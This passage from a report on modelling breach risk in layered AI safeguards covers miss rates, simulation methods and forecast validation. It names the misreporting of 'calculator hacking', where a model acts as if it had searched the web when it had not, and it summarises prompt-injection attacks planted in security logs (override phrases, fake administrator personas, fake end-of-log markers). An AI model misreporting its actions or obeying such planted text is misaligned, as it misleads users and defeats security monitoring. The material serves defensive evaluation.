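The overall rate is thus an average weighted by dataset size. A deployer should instead weight it by the mix of actions its own agents perform. If half of the harmful actions were of the cloud type, the miss rate would be 0.5 × 52.9% + 0.5 × 6.1% = 29.5%. Reweighting cannot account for actions that appear in none of the datasets. On the code snippets from another team, the rule layer missed 431 of 558, or 77%, when Yang counted referrals to a human as misses.

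False-refusal rates also vary with the setting. Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe blocked 1.8% of the ordinary instructions used to set its threshold, but 26% of the harmless requests in their benchmark.

### How quickly a measured rate goes out of date

Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of their data and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. If the rise was steady, the average over the period was about 2.9%, or 14 times the initial rate. If this detector were the only safeguard, a yearly loss estimate based on the first month's test would be too low by about the same factor.

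Retraining the detector every week on its own past verdicts, with no new human labels, slowed the decline and cut the miss rate over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, with 0.1% of harmless requests blocked. This works only while new jailbreaks resemble old ones, because the detector labels its own training data and would mark an entirely new kind of attack as harmless. The data are from 2023, and the researchers assumed that attackers were not trying to evade this detector, so one that attackers are probing could go out of date sooner.

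A layer that relies on a language model can also change when the model's developer releases a new version. In Yang's study, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of 560 harmful actions as a judge, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21, with referrals to a human counted as catches. The newer model also raised fewer false alarms, on 4 of 379 harmless actions compared with 76, so it was not simply a worse judge. But a breach simulation that used the older miss rate would have understated the newer model's chance of a miss by a factor of more than four. Part of the difference may come from how Yang ran the tests, because an earlier run recorded as Sonnet 4.6 had 38 misses and only 6 false alarms.

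The model version can change during a test. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign of the switch was the model name logged with each call. The older model judged 79% of the harmful actions in the held-out dataset but 32% of those in the project's internal benchmark, so comparing the judge's miss rates on the two datasets would partly have meant comparing two different models.

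## How assumptions change the result

A breach estimate can be wrong for reasons that need different remedies. *NUREG-1855* (2017), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on uncertainty in risk models of power plants, distinguishes chance from lack of knowledge. Chance makes the number of breaches vary even if every input is exact, so one year may bring three and the next seven. Inputs are uncertain because a developer knows how a layer did in a test but not its true miss rate. The model's form is also uncertain. For example, it may be unclear whether two layers fail together because of shared difficulty or a common cause.

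### Simulating in two loops

A nested simulation keeps chance apart from uncertainty about inputs:

1. In the outer loop, the program draws one value for each uncertain input, such as the correlation between two layers.
2. In the inner loop, it simulates many attacks with those values fixed and records the breach rate and the losses.
3. It returns to the outer loop, draws new values and repeats.

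*RAGS Volume 3 Part A* (2001), the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance on risk at contaminated sites, gives an example with 1,000 outer draws and 5,000 inner ones, which produces 1,000 distributions of risk. *An Integrated Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in High Temperature Gas Cooled Reactors* (2024) describes software that combines such distributions into a probability box, a band that shows how far the curve could move. In the running example, if the correlation could be anything from 0 to 0.3, the chance that an attempt costs more than $100,000 lies between 0.36% and 1.8%.

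Suppose the correlation is either 0 or 0.3, with equal probability, and attackers make 1,000 attempts a year. The expected number of breaches is then 5 or 25, and chance moves the yearly count by about 2 or 5, respectively. A program that drew a new correlation for every attempt would predict about 15 breaches, give or take 4, but a count near 15 is unlikely at either correlation. The nested simulation gives a separate answer for each correlation. It also shows that 13% of the variance in the yearly count comes from chance and 87% from not knowing the correlation, and that testing could reduce only the latter.

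The total number of simulation runs is the number of outer draws times the number of inner runs, as *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020) points out. Reducing the number of inner runs distorts the result, because their noise looks like uncertainty about the inputs. If each miss rate in the running example comes from a test with 100 attacks, 1,000 inner runs per draw would overstate the spread of breach rates by more than a quarter. With only two layers, the developer can replace the inner runs with the exact formula.

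More runs in either loop won't correct a wrong range. If a modeller assumes the correlation is between 0 and 0.1 when it is 0.3, every simulated breach rate will fall between 0.5% and 1.2%, but the true rate is 2.5%.

The outer draws also need to reflect any data the inputs share. The NRC requires analysts to consider the "state-of-knowledge correlation", which arises when the probabilities of two events are estimated from the same data. Suppose a classifier stopped all 50 test attacks, and the developer also uses that result for a second, similar classifier. Laplace's rule gives each a miss rate of 1 in 52, and drawing the two rates separately gives an average joint miss rate of 1 in 2,704. But if the test was too easy, both estimates are too low. Drawing one miss rate and using it for both layers gives an average of 1 in 1,378, almost twice as high, even if the layers fail independently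 at any given miss rate.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input and keeps the others fixed. In the table, the ranges for the miss rates are the exact 95% intervals for 10 and 5 misses in 100 attacks. The other two changes are merely plausible.

| Input changed | New value | Breach within 10 attempts | Breach within 1,000 attempts | Expected loss per attempt |
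|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 4.9% | 99.3% | $925 |
| Input classifier's miss rate (10%) | 4.9% or 17.6% | 2.4% or 8.5% | 91% or 100% | $453 or $1,628 |
| Output classifier's miss rate (5%) | 1.6% or 11.3% | 1.6% or 10.7% | 80% or 100% | $296 or $2,091 |
| Correlation (0) | 0.3 | 22% | 100% | $4,554 |
| Maximum loss ($500,000) | $5 million | 4.9% | 99.3% | $8,425 |

Which input matters most depends on the result being estimated. The correlation has the largest effect on the chance of a breach within 10 attempts, but hardly any on the chance within 1,000 attempts, where a breach is nearly certain anyway. The maximum loss doesn't affect either chance, but it has the largest effect on the expected loss because it raises the mean loss about ninefold, from $185,000 to $1,685,000.

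Changing every input by the same percentage would have been less useful. With independent layers, the expected loss is the product of the two miss rates and the mean loss, so raising any of these by 10% raises the expected loss by 10%. *RAGS Volume 3 Part A* notes that this kind of comparison can't rank the inputs of a multiplicative formula. The ranking has to account for how far each input could plausibly move.

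The model's form can matter more than its inputs. If requests differ in difficulty, as in the Beta version of the running example, the chance of a breach after 1,000 attempts at one request falls from 99.3% to 65%, a larger change than any in the table. According to the NRC, analysts could weight several models by credibility, but they usually choose one and test whether a credible alternative would change the decision. Neither method covers routes to harm that nobody has thought of. For those, the NRC relies on safety margins, several lines of defence and monitoring.

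### Interactions and Sobol indices

Changing one assumption at a time misses interactions between them. Raising only the correlation to 0.3 adds about $3,600 to the expected loss per attempt, and raising only the maximum loss adds $7,500. Making both changes raises the expected loss from $925 to $41,477, compared with about $12,000 if the two increases were simply added, because breaches become both more frequent and more costly, and these effects multiply.

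Variance-based analysis varies all the inputs together and divides the variance of the result among them. The first-order Sobol index of an input X is the share of that variance due to X alone:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

Y is the result, here the expected loss per attempt, and E[Y | X] is its average when X is fixed and the other inputs vary. A small example needs only four equally likely cases:

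| | Maximum loss $500,000 | Maximum loss $5 million | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0 | $925 | $8,425 | $4,675 |
| Correlation 0.3 | $4,554 | $41,477 | $23,015 |
| Average | $2,739 | $24,951 | $13,845 |

The average result for each correlation is $9,170 from the overall average, and the standard deviation of all four results is about $16,170. The correlation's index is therefore (9,170/16,170)², or 32%. The same calculation gives 47% for the maximum loss. The remaining 21% comes from the interaction between the two. An input's total index includes its interactions, so it is 53% for the correlation and 68% for the maximum loss. These add up to more than 100% because both include the 21%.

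This simple division requires the inputs to be independent, and it depends on the probabilities assigned to them. If the higher maximum loss has a 10% chance instead of 50%, the first-order index for maximum loss rises to 59%, because a rare extreme value dominates the variance. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* finds that no single factor dominates the uncertainty, but it uses a different measure, Borgonovo's delta, which compares the whole distribution of risk before and after fixing one factor.

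### Simulating rare breaches

Direct simulation spends nearly all its runs on attacks that fail. Importance sampling makes breaches more common in the simulation, then gives each one a smaller weight to correct for this:

estimated breach probability = (1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

N is the number of runs, and I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a breach and 0 otherwise. Run i has probability p(xᵢ) in the original model and q(xᵢ) in the altered simulation.

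In the running example, the program could raise both miss rates to 50%. About a quarter of the runs would then end in a breach, each with a weight of (0.10 × 0.05)/(0.50 × 0.50) = 0.02. With 10,000 runs, the estimate is about 2,500 × 0.02/10,000, or 0.5%, as before, but its relative error is 1.7% instead of 14%. Reducing the relative error to 1% takes about 30,000 runs instead of two million.

The method fails if the altered simulation leaves out the real route to a breach. In the earlier example, a common cause defeats both classifiers in 1% of attacks, and the true breach probability is 1.36%. A simulation that never draws this cause will settle on 0.36%, with a small standard error that does not reveal the problem. If a simulation draws the cause once in 10,000 runs on average, each such run has a weight of about 100. An estimate from 10,000 runs is then 0.36% if the cause does not appear,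 1.36% if it appears once and 2.36% if it appears twice. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that the estimate can collapse even when the altered simulation produces more failures.

Researchers have applied importance sampling to language models themselves. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) found that importance sampling beat random sampling at estimating how often rare inputs make small models produce a given output. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model answers a particular query harmfully. For some queries, a harmful answer appears only after 10,000 or more samples, so the method draws answers from a less safe model and reweights them. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier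 and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and periodically move effort to partly written answers that seem more likely to turn harmful. This method could do badly if harmful answers tend to begin harmlessly.

These methods can estimate the success rate for one prompt, but they can't turn a red team's discoveries into a breach rate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability". Calculating the weights requires p, how often real attackers would use a given prompt, which nobody knows.

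### Cautious inputs and best estimates

A cautious developer might enter the worst value in the one-at-a-time table for every input. The joint miss rate then rises to 5.6% and the expected loss per attempt to about $94,000, a hundred times the original figure. If each of the four inputs independently had a 2.5% chance of being at least that bad, the chance of all four being that bad would be about 1 in 2.6 million.

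A cautious assumption about one risk can also hide another, as the NRC warns. In Moulton and colleagues' test, leaks of personal data account for 58% of the unprotected system's expected loss. Raising the maximum cost of a leak to $5 million increases that share to 93% and makes the other attacks seem hardly worth defending against.

Best estimates, by contrast, understate the expected loss. If the developer's best guesses are a correlation of 0 and a maximum loss of $500,000, the model gives $925, the lowest of the four results in the Sobol example. The average of the four is $13,845, about 15 times as high. Using the average takes the bad cases into account without assuming that they all happen, and many of the NRC's acceptance guidelines apply to the mean of the uncertainty distribution. But the mean doesn't show that there is a one-in-four chance that the expected loss is $41,477, so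 a developer who couldn't afford that much also needs the upper percentiles.

### Whether the choice of safeguard changes

A developer choosing between two safeguards needs to know how often the better choice changes across plausible inputs. For each set of sampled inputs, the program should simulate both safeguards and record the difference between their breach rates. Comparing separately calculated ranges can make a clear choice look doubtful, because many inputs raise or lower both rates together.

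Access control avoids about $115,000 more in losses than redaction per round of the five attacks, calculated by hand from Moulton and colleagues' counts. The difference is the same whether a leak of personal data can cost at most $500,000 or $5 million, because both safeguards stopped every attempt to extract personal data.

The return on control is less stable. Access control avoids 1.64 times as much loss as redaction with the lower maximum, but only 1.07 times as much with the higher one. If redaction costs $30,000 and access control $40,000, redaction has the better return with the higher maximum. With one round of attacks a year, access control would still save $115,000 more for an extra $10,000. The net saving is the better guide for a developer who can install only one of them. Such checks should cover the scoring rules as well as the numbers, since several of Yang's comparisons changed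 depending on whether referrals to a human counted as catches or misses.

In other cases the choice does depend on an uncertain input. Suppose the developer in the running example has installed the input classifier and wants a second layer. One option is the output classifier, which misses 5% of attacks but may miss the same ones as the input classifier. The other is a text-pattern filter that costs the same, misses 10% and is known to fail independently of the input classifier. The joint miss rate with the filter is 1%. With the output classifier, it is 0.5% if the correlation between the two classifiers' misses is 0, 1.2% if it is 0.1 and 2.5% if it is 0.3. The filter is the better choice if the correlation is above 0.076.

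### What to measure next

Murray and colleagues suggest that risk models can guide new evaluations by identifying the largest sources of uncertainty, but the input that causes the most uncertainty may not affect a given decision. The maximum loss had the largest Sobol index, but knowing it exactly wouldn't help the developer choose between the output classifier and the filter, because it multiplies the losses from both. It would help the developer decide whether a second layer is worth its cost.

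The value of a measurement is how much it is expected to improve the decision. Suppose the developer considers correlations of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 equally likely. The output classifier's joint miss rate is then 1.4% on average, so without more information the developer should choose the filter, whose joint miss rate is 1%. If a test could reveal the correlation, the developer would switch to the output classifier only if the correlation were 0, which has a one in three chance, and the joint miss rate would then fall by 0.5 percentage points. With an average loss of $185,000 per breach, perfect knowledge of the correlation is worth ⅓ × 0.005 × $185,000, or about $308 per attempt. At 1,000 attempts a year, that is $308,000, if each breach does new damage.

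A real test gives imperfect knowledge, but a small one may be enough. Suppose the developer tests the output classifier on 100 attacks that got past the input classifier. The best rule is to choose the output classifier if it misses nine or fewer and the filter otherwise. This test is worth about $270 per attempt, nearly 90% of the value of perfect knowledge.

Some variation will remain however much the developer measures. *RAGS Volume 3 Part A* gives the example of body weight, where more data improve the estimate of the distribution but people still differ. Similarly, more incident records would improve the estimate of the average cost of a breach, but some breaches would still cost far more than others.

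After each test, the developer can update the probabilities and recalculate which test is worth most. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (2020) develops this approach for engineering structures and treats the failure probability as uncertain. When no available test is worth more than it costs, the developer should stop testing and choose.

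## Checking the models against reality

A sensitivity analysis shows how far a breach estimate moves when its assumptions change, but not which assumptions are true. A model can pass four kinds of check, each harder than the one before:

- Code check: the program computes what its designer intended.
- Input check: success rates from one set of attacks predict the results of later tests.
- Stack check: an estimate built from separate layers predicts the result of an attack on the assembled system.
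- Field check: the forecast matches breaches and losses in actual use.

Most published models have passed only the code check. Moulton and colleagues' simulated losses, for example, agree with hand calculations. Under "validation" they list their five families of attack, a check of their detector for personal data, automated scoring and reproducible conditions, including a fixed random seed. None of these tests a prediction on attacks that weren't used to build the model. A fixed seed only ensures that the program gives the same answer every time, even if its formula or miss rate is wrong.

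Feng and colleagues passed an input check by predicting ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request, though the later attempts used the same attacks on the same requests. On the stack check, composed estimates were clearly too low for most of Alotaibi and Ahmed's stacks but within a factor of two for most of Luo and Han's combinations.

A limited search of the research literature found no forecast of breaches in language-model safeguards that anyone had compared with actual breaches or losses in use. Murray and colleagues consider reports of AI incidents too scarce for robust quantitative analysis.

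### A simulated analyst and a real one

The clearest example of an input check failing comes from computer security. Companies use language models to read security logs, which record events such as web requests and login attempts. These logs include the web addresses and usernames that attackers send, so attackers can insert instructions to the model into the record of their own attack.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested four kinds of injected instruction. A direct override tells the model to ignore its previous instructions. A persona hijack is written as if it came from a security administrator. Context manipulation adds a fake end-of-log marker followed by a harmless verdict. An obfuscated payload makes the instruction look like encoded text.

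They tested each of the four kinds of injection against four set-ups: a bare prompt, tags marking the log as untrusted data, the tags plus a keyword filter, and the tags plus a restriction of the output to fixed forms. In each set-up, the model had to classify events, summarise them or recommend a response. Each of the resulting 48 conditions had 120 malicious and 80 harmless log entries. An injection counted as successful if the model called an attack harmless, left it out of the summary or played it down, or advised doing nothing.

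The real analyst was OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, and the simulated one was a program calibrated to success rates from earlier research. The program used a fixed calculation on each log entry instead of random draws, so its results can be reproduced exactly. The last column of the table, calculated from the published results, shows the average error of a forecast that no injection would work.

| Task | Correlation between simulated and real success rates | Mean absolute error of the simulation | Error of forecasting 0% everywhere |
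|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.22 | 30 points | 13 points |
| Summarisation | 0.42 | 27 points | 26 points |
| Recommending a response | 0.47 | 22 points | 13 points |

The simulation did worse on all three tasks than always forecasting zero would have. Always forecasting zero would be no use to a defender, though, since one attack succeeded 96% of the time. With only 16 conditions per task, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 before it is unlikely to be due to chance, and none of the three does.

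The simulation overestimated direct overrides and underestimated how well context manipulation would survive the defences. It predicted that overrides would succeed 92% of the time in classification with a bare prompt, but they never succeeded. Overrides were strong attacks in the earlier research, and Pandey and Bhujang think developers have since trained models to resist the well-known override phrase. For context manipulation in summaries, the simulation predicted a 95% success rate with a bare prompt, and the real rate was 96%. The attack still succeeded 75% of the time with tags, 27% with the keyword filter and 38% with restricted output.

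A developer who relied on the simulation would have spent money stopping an attack that no longer worked. The developer also could not assume that each extra defence helps, because persona hijacks succeeded in 15% of classifications with tags alone and in 33% with tags and restricted output.

GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so these success rates probably don't describe current systems. The logs were synthetic, and the attackers couldn't adapt to the model's answers. Pandey and Bhujang didn't build the simulation to forecast this particular model, and one calibrated on recent tests of it might do much better. They recommend using simulated results as hypotheses and rerunning the real tests whenever the model or the prompt changes.

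### Designing a stack check

A fair test of a composed estimate settles everything that could later be adjusted before the first attack:

1. The modeller writes down a breach rate and a range for one exact version of the stack, and gives the forecast to somebody else to keep.
2. The testers fix the definition of a breach, the grader, the unit (attempt or campaign) and the attackers' budget.
3. New attackers, who supplied none of the model's inputs, attack the assembled system and adapt as they go. Neither they nor the graders know the forecast.
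4. The testers score the forecast and compare it with a simple alternative, such as the previous version's breach rate or the best single layer's.

The measured breach rate depends as much on the grader as on the attackers. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a harmful request into a language with little training data. The average success rate was 96.0% when the grader matched keywords and 2.7% when a language model judged the answers. Someone who chose the grader after the test could make almost any forecast look right.

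In the running example, suppose the miss rates of 10% and 5% came from 100 attacks on each classifier, and the modeller assumes that the layers fail independently. Allowing for the small samples and for chance variation in the test, the model predicts roughly 1 to 16 breaches in 1,000 independent attempts. If the correlation is really 0.3, the expected number is about 25, and there is around a 95% chance of seeing more than 16. So 1,000 attempts would be enough to expose a moderate correlation the modeller had left out.

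A test can refute a forecast only if the forecast excludes some possible results. A prediction of between 0 and 200 breaches would almost certainly be right, but it would not help anyone choose a safeguard.

### Scoring the forecast

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) explains this with weather forecasts. A reliability diagram plots how often it rained on the days with a given forecast probability of rain against that probability, and a calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. The diagram can't be used to judge the forecast for any single day. It also doesn't depend on how the forecaster arrived at the numbers, so a Monte Carlo simulation and an expert's guess can be tested the same way.

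One overall breach rate for one stack gives a single point on a calibration diagram, so a modeller checking calibration needs many forecasts, for example one for each type of attack and each version of the stack.

The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell likely breaches from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ)²

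Here fᵢ is the forecast probability for attempt i, and yᵢ is 1 if the attempt causes a breach and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. In Darapaneni and colleagues' illustrative system, 6% of direct and 42% of indirect injections get through. With equal numbers of each, a forecaster who always says 24% is calibrated and scores 0.182 on average. A forecaster who says 6% for direct and 42% for indirect injections is also calibrated but scores 0.150 on average.

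For rare breaches, the Brier score barely separates a good forecast from a bad one. If the true rate is 2.5%, a forecast of 2.5% scores 0.0244 on average and a forecast of 0.5% scores 0.0248. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, separates them more, with averages of 0.117 and 0.137. It also gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% if a breach occurs. But both scores depend on the same handful of breaches, so changing the score doesn't remove the need for a large test.

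### How many attempts a test needs

The formula that gave an upper bound of 5.8% after 50 clean attempts also works in reverse. To exclude a breach rate p with 95% confidence, a tester needs n independent attempts without a breach, where (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 5%. That is about 120 attempts for a rate of 2.5% and about 600 for 0.5%. If the testers allow for one or two breaches, they need more attempts:

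| Breaches allowed | Attempts to exclude 2.5% | Attempts to exclude 0.5% | Chance of passing the 0.5% test if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 598 | 55% |
| 1 | 188 | 947 | 76% |
| 2 | 250 | 1,258 | 87% |

The last column is a reason to plan a larger test. Even a stack five times better than required fails the smallest version nearly half the time, because a single successful attack is enough to fail it. Testers have to choose the row in advance. If they start with 598 attempts and extend the test each time the stack fails, a bad stack gets several chances to pass.

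Testers can rule out a high breach rate more easily than they can confirm a forecast. Zero breaches in 598 attempts is consistent with a true rate of 0.4% or of one in a million. To measure a rate of about 0.5% to within half its value, testers need around 15 breaches, which takes about 3,000 attempts. If the attempts belong to longer campaigns, the same numbers apply to campaigns, which take far more work to run.

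### Forecasts of ordinary misbehaviour

The closest thing to a field check for language models covers ordinary users rather than attackers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave in use, for 20 categories of misbehaviour such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. For GPT-5.4, they froze the forecasts before looking at the production figures, although the forecasts include a change to the method made after the model's release.

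Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. But overall they were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They beat that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, and their average logarithmic score was not lower. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

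The team also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats that outside researchers could also use. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that 95% of forecasts from those chats were within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rate. For a breach rate of 0.5%, that range would run from 0.05% to 5.5%.

The same grader scored the forecasts and the production data, so any mistake it made consistently would not show up as a forecasting error. The method also replays old conversations word for word, while an attacker whose jailbreak stops working would write a new one. Its forecasts would probably be too low for adaptive attackers.

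### Why breaches in use are hard to count

An attack that gets past every layer triggers no alarm, so developers learn about the breach only if somebody reports it or a later investigation finds it. If they discover one breach in five, a correct forecast of five a year would appear five times too high.

Poor detection can also make safeguards look less effective than they are. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions* (2022) used a survey in which 993 firms reported their own incidents. Firms that invest little in security may not notice attacks, so the study probably understates how much basic precautions help. In *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, Woods and Böhme warn more generally that simple statistical relationships between security and harm can be spurious. One possible reason is that the firms that attract the most attacks also buy the most protection.

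The number of attempts is usually unknown as well. Five breaches in a year could come from 1,000 attempts with a 0.5% success rate or 200 attempts with a 2.5% rate. A model that assumed the first would seem accurate even if the second were true, but its predictions would be badly wrong if the number of attackers changed.

The safeguards also change over time, and with daily updates a year's record covers hundreds of slightly different versions. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this.

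Murray and colleagues propose a cruder check using real-world data. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and yearly harm figures stay flat, they would count that as significant evidence against the model. This check could catch a very large error, but few annual totals would fall outside a range as wide as the one their team gives for ransomware losses.

### The record of cyber-risk models

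Models of conventional cyber risk have had more field checks. Peters and Eian (2026), in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, used 12 weeks of data on about 111,000 machines at 23 organisations. Their model estimated each machine's probability of a security incident in the following week. They trained it on the earlier weeks and scored it on the next one.

The model ranked machines well. Given one machine that went on to have an incident and one that didn't, it assigned the higher risk to the first about 90% of the time. Its calibration slope, which is 1 for a calibrated forecaster, averaged 1.00 and ranged from 0.72 to 1.30. Its average calibration error and accuracy are weaker evidence of skill, because only 0.134% of machines had an incident in a typical week. The calibration error was 0.094 percentage points, compared with about 0.134 points for a forecast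 of zero risk for every machine. Always predicting no incident would match the model's accuracy of 99.87%.

The weekly totals were much less predictable than the individual machines. The variance in the number of affected machines was about 37 times what it would be if incidents were independent. With an average of around 106 affected machines a week, that implies a typical deviation of about 63, compared with about 10 under independence. Breaches of language models could cluster in the same way when one jailbreak spreads among many attackers. A loss exceedance curve that assumes independence would then greatly underestimate how often bad years occur.

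Peters and Eian's data have the detection problem too. The records cover reported incidents rather than confirmed compromises and leave out unmonitored machines.

Yearly forecasts are harder to check because each year gives only one result. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023) uses a model in which each attack temporarily makes others more likely. The paper fits the model to data up to the end of 2021, simulates 2022 ten thousand times, and compares the actual number of attacks with the 5th and 95th percentiles of the simulations. A forecast with badly chosen ranges could easily pass a test of one year.

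Forecasts of how large losses are have done worse than forecasts of how often they happen. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) found that sorting events into types of cyber risk helped to model their frequency. But models that used these types to forecast the size of losses often did no better than models with random categories.

According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), the steady profits of cyber insurers, who have money at stake, suggest that their pricing works in the aggregate but reveal little about whether the price for any one policyholder is accurate. Exclusions and limits on catastrophic losses also protect those profits. An insurer could therefore make money from AI developers as a group while misjudging each developer's safeguards.

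Estimates of extreme losses are the least tested. After a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled computers around the world in 2024, the modelling firm CyberCube said an insured loss of that size should be expected every two to six years, according to the reinsurance news site Artemis. CyberCube also said that it might be the largest single loss in the history of dedicated cyber insurance. Even at a chance of one in six per year, a decade without such a loss would have had a probability of only 16%. Both statements can be true if the amount of insurance has grown quickly, because the same event would have cost insurers less in earlier years. The loss estimates were also preliminary.

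In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) started from a list of 24 cyber catastrophes over 30 years. Only six of these happened in the last decade, too few to test the shape of the distribution. They therefore added more than 150 smaller events from insurance claims, using the number of victims as a stand-in for the economic loss. The data plausibly fit a power law in which each tenfold increase in size makes an event five to seven times less likely. Extrapolating from it, they expect a loss of $100 billion to $250 billion about once every 206 years. Fifty years without such a loss would provide little evidence for or against this estimate, because the probability of that happening is 78% if the estimate is correct and 62% if the true frequency is twice as high.
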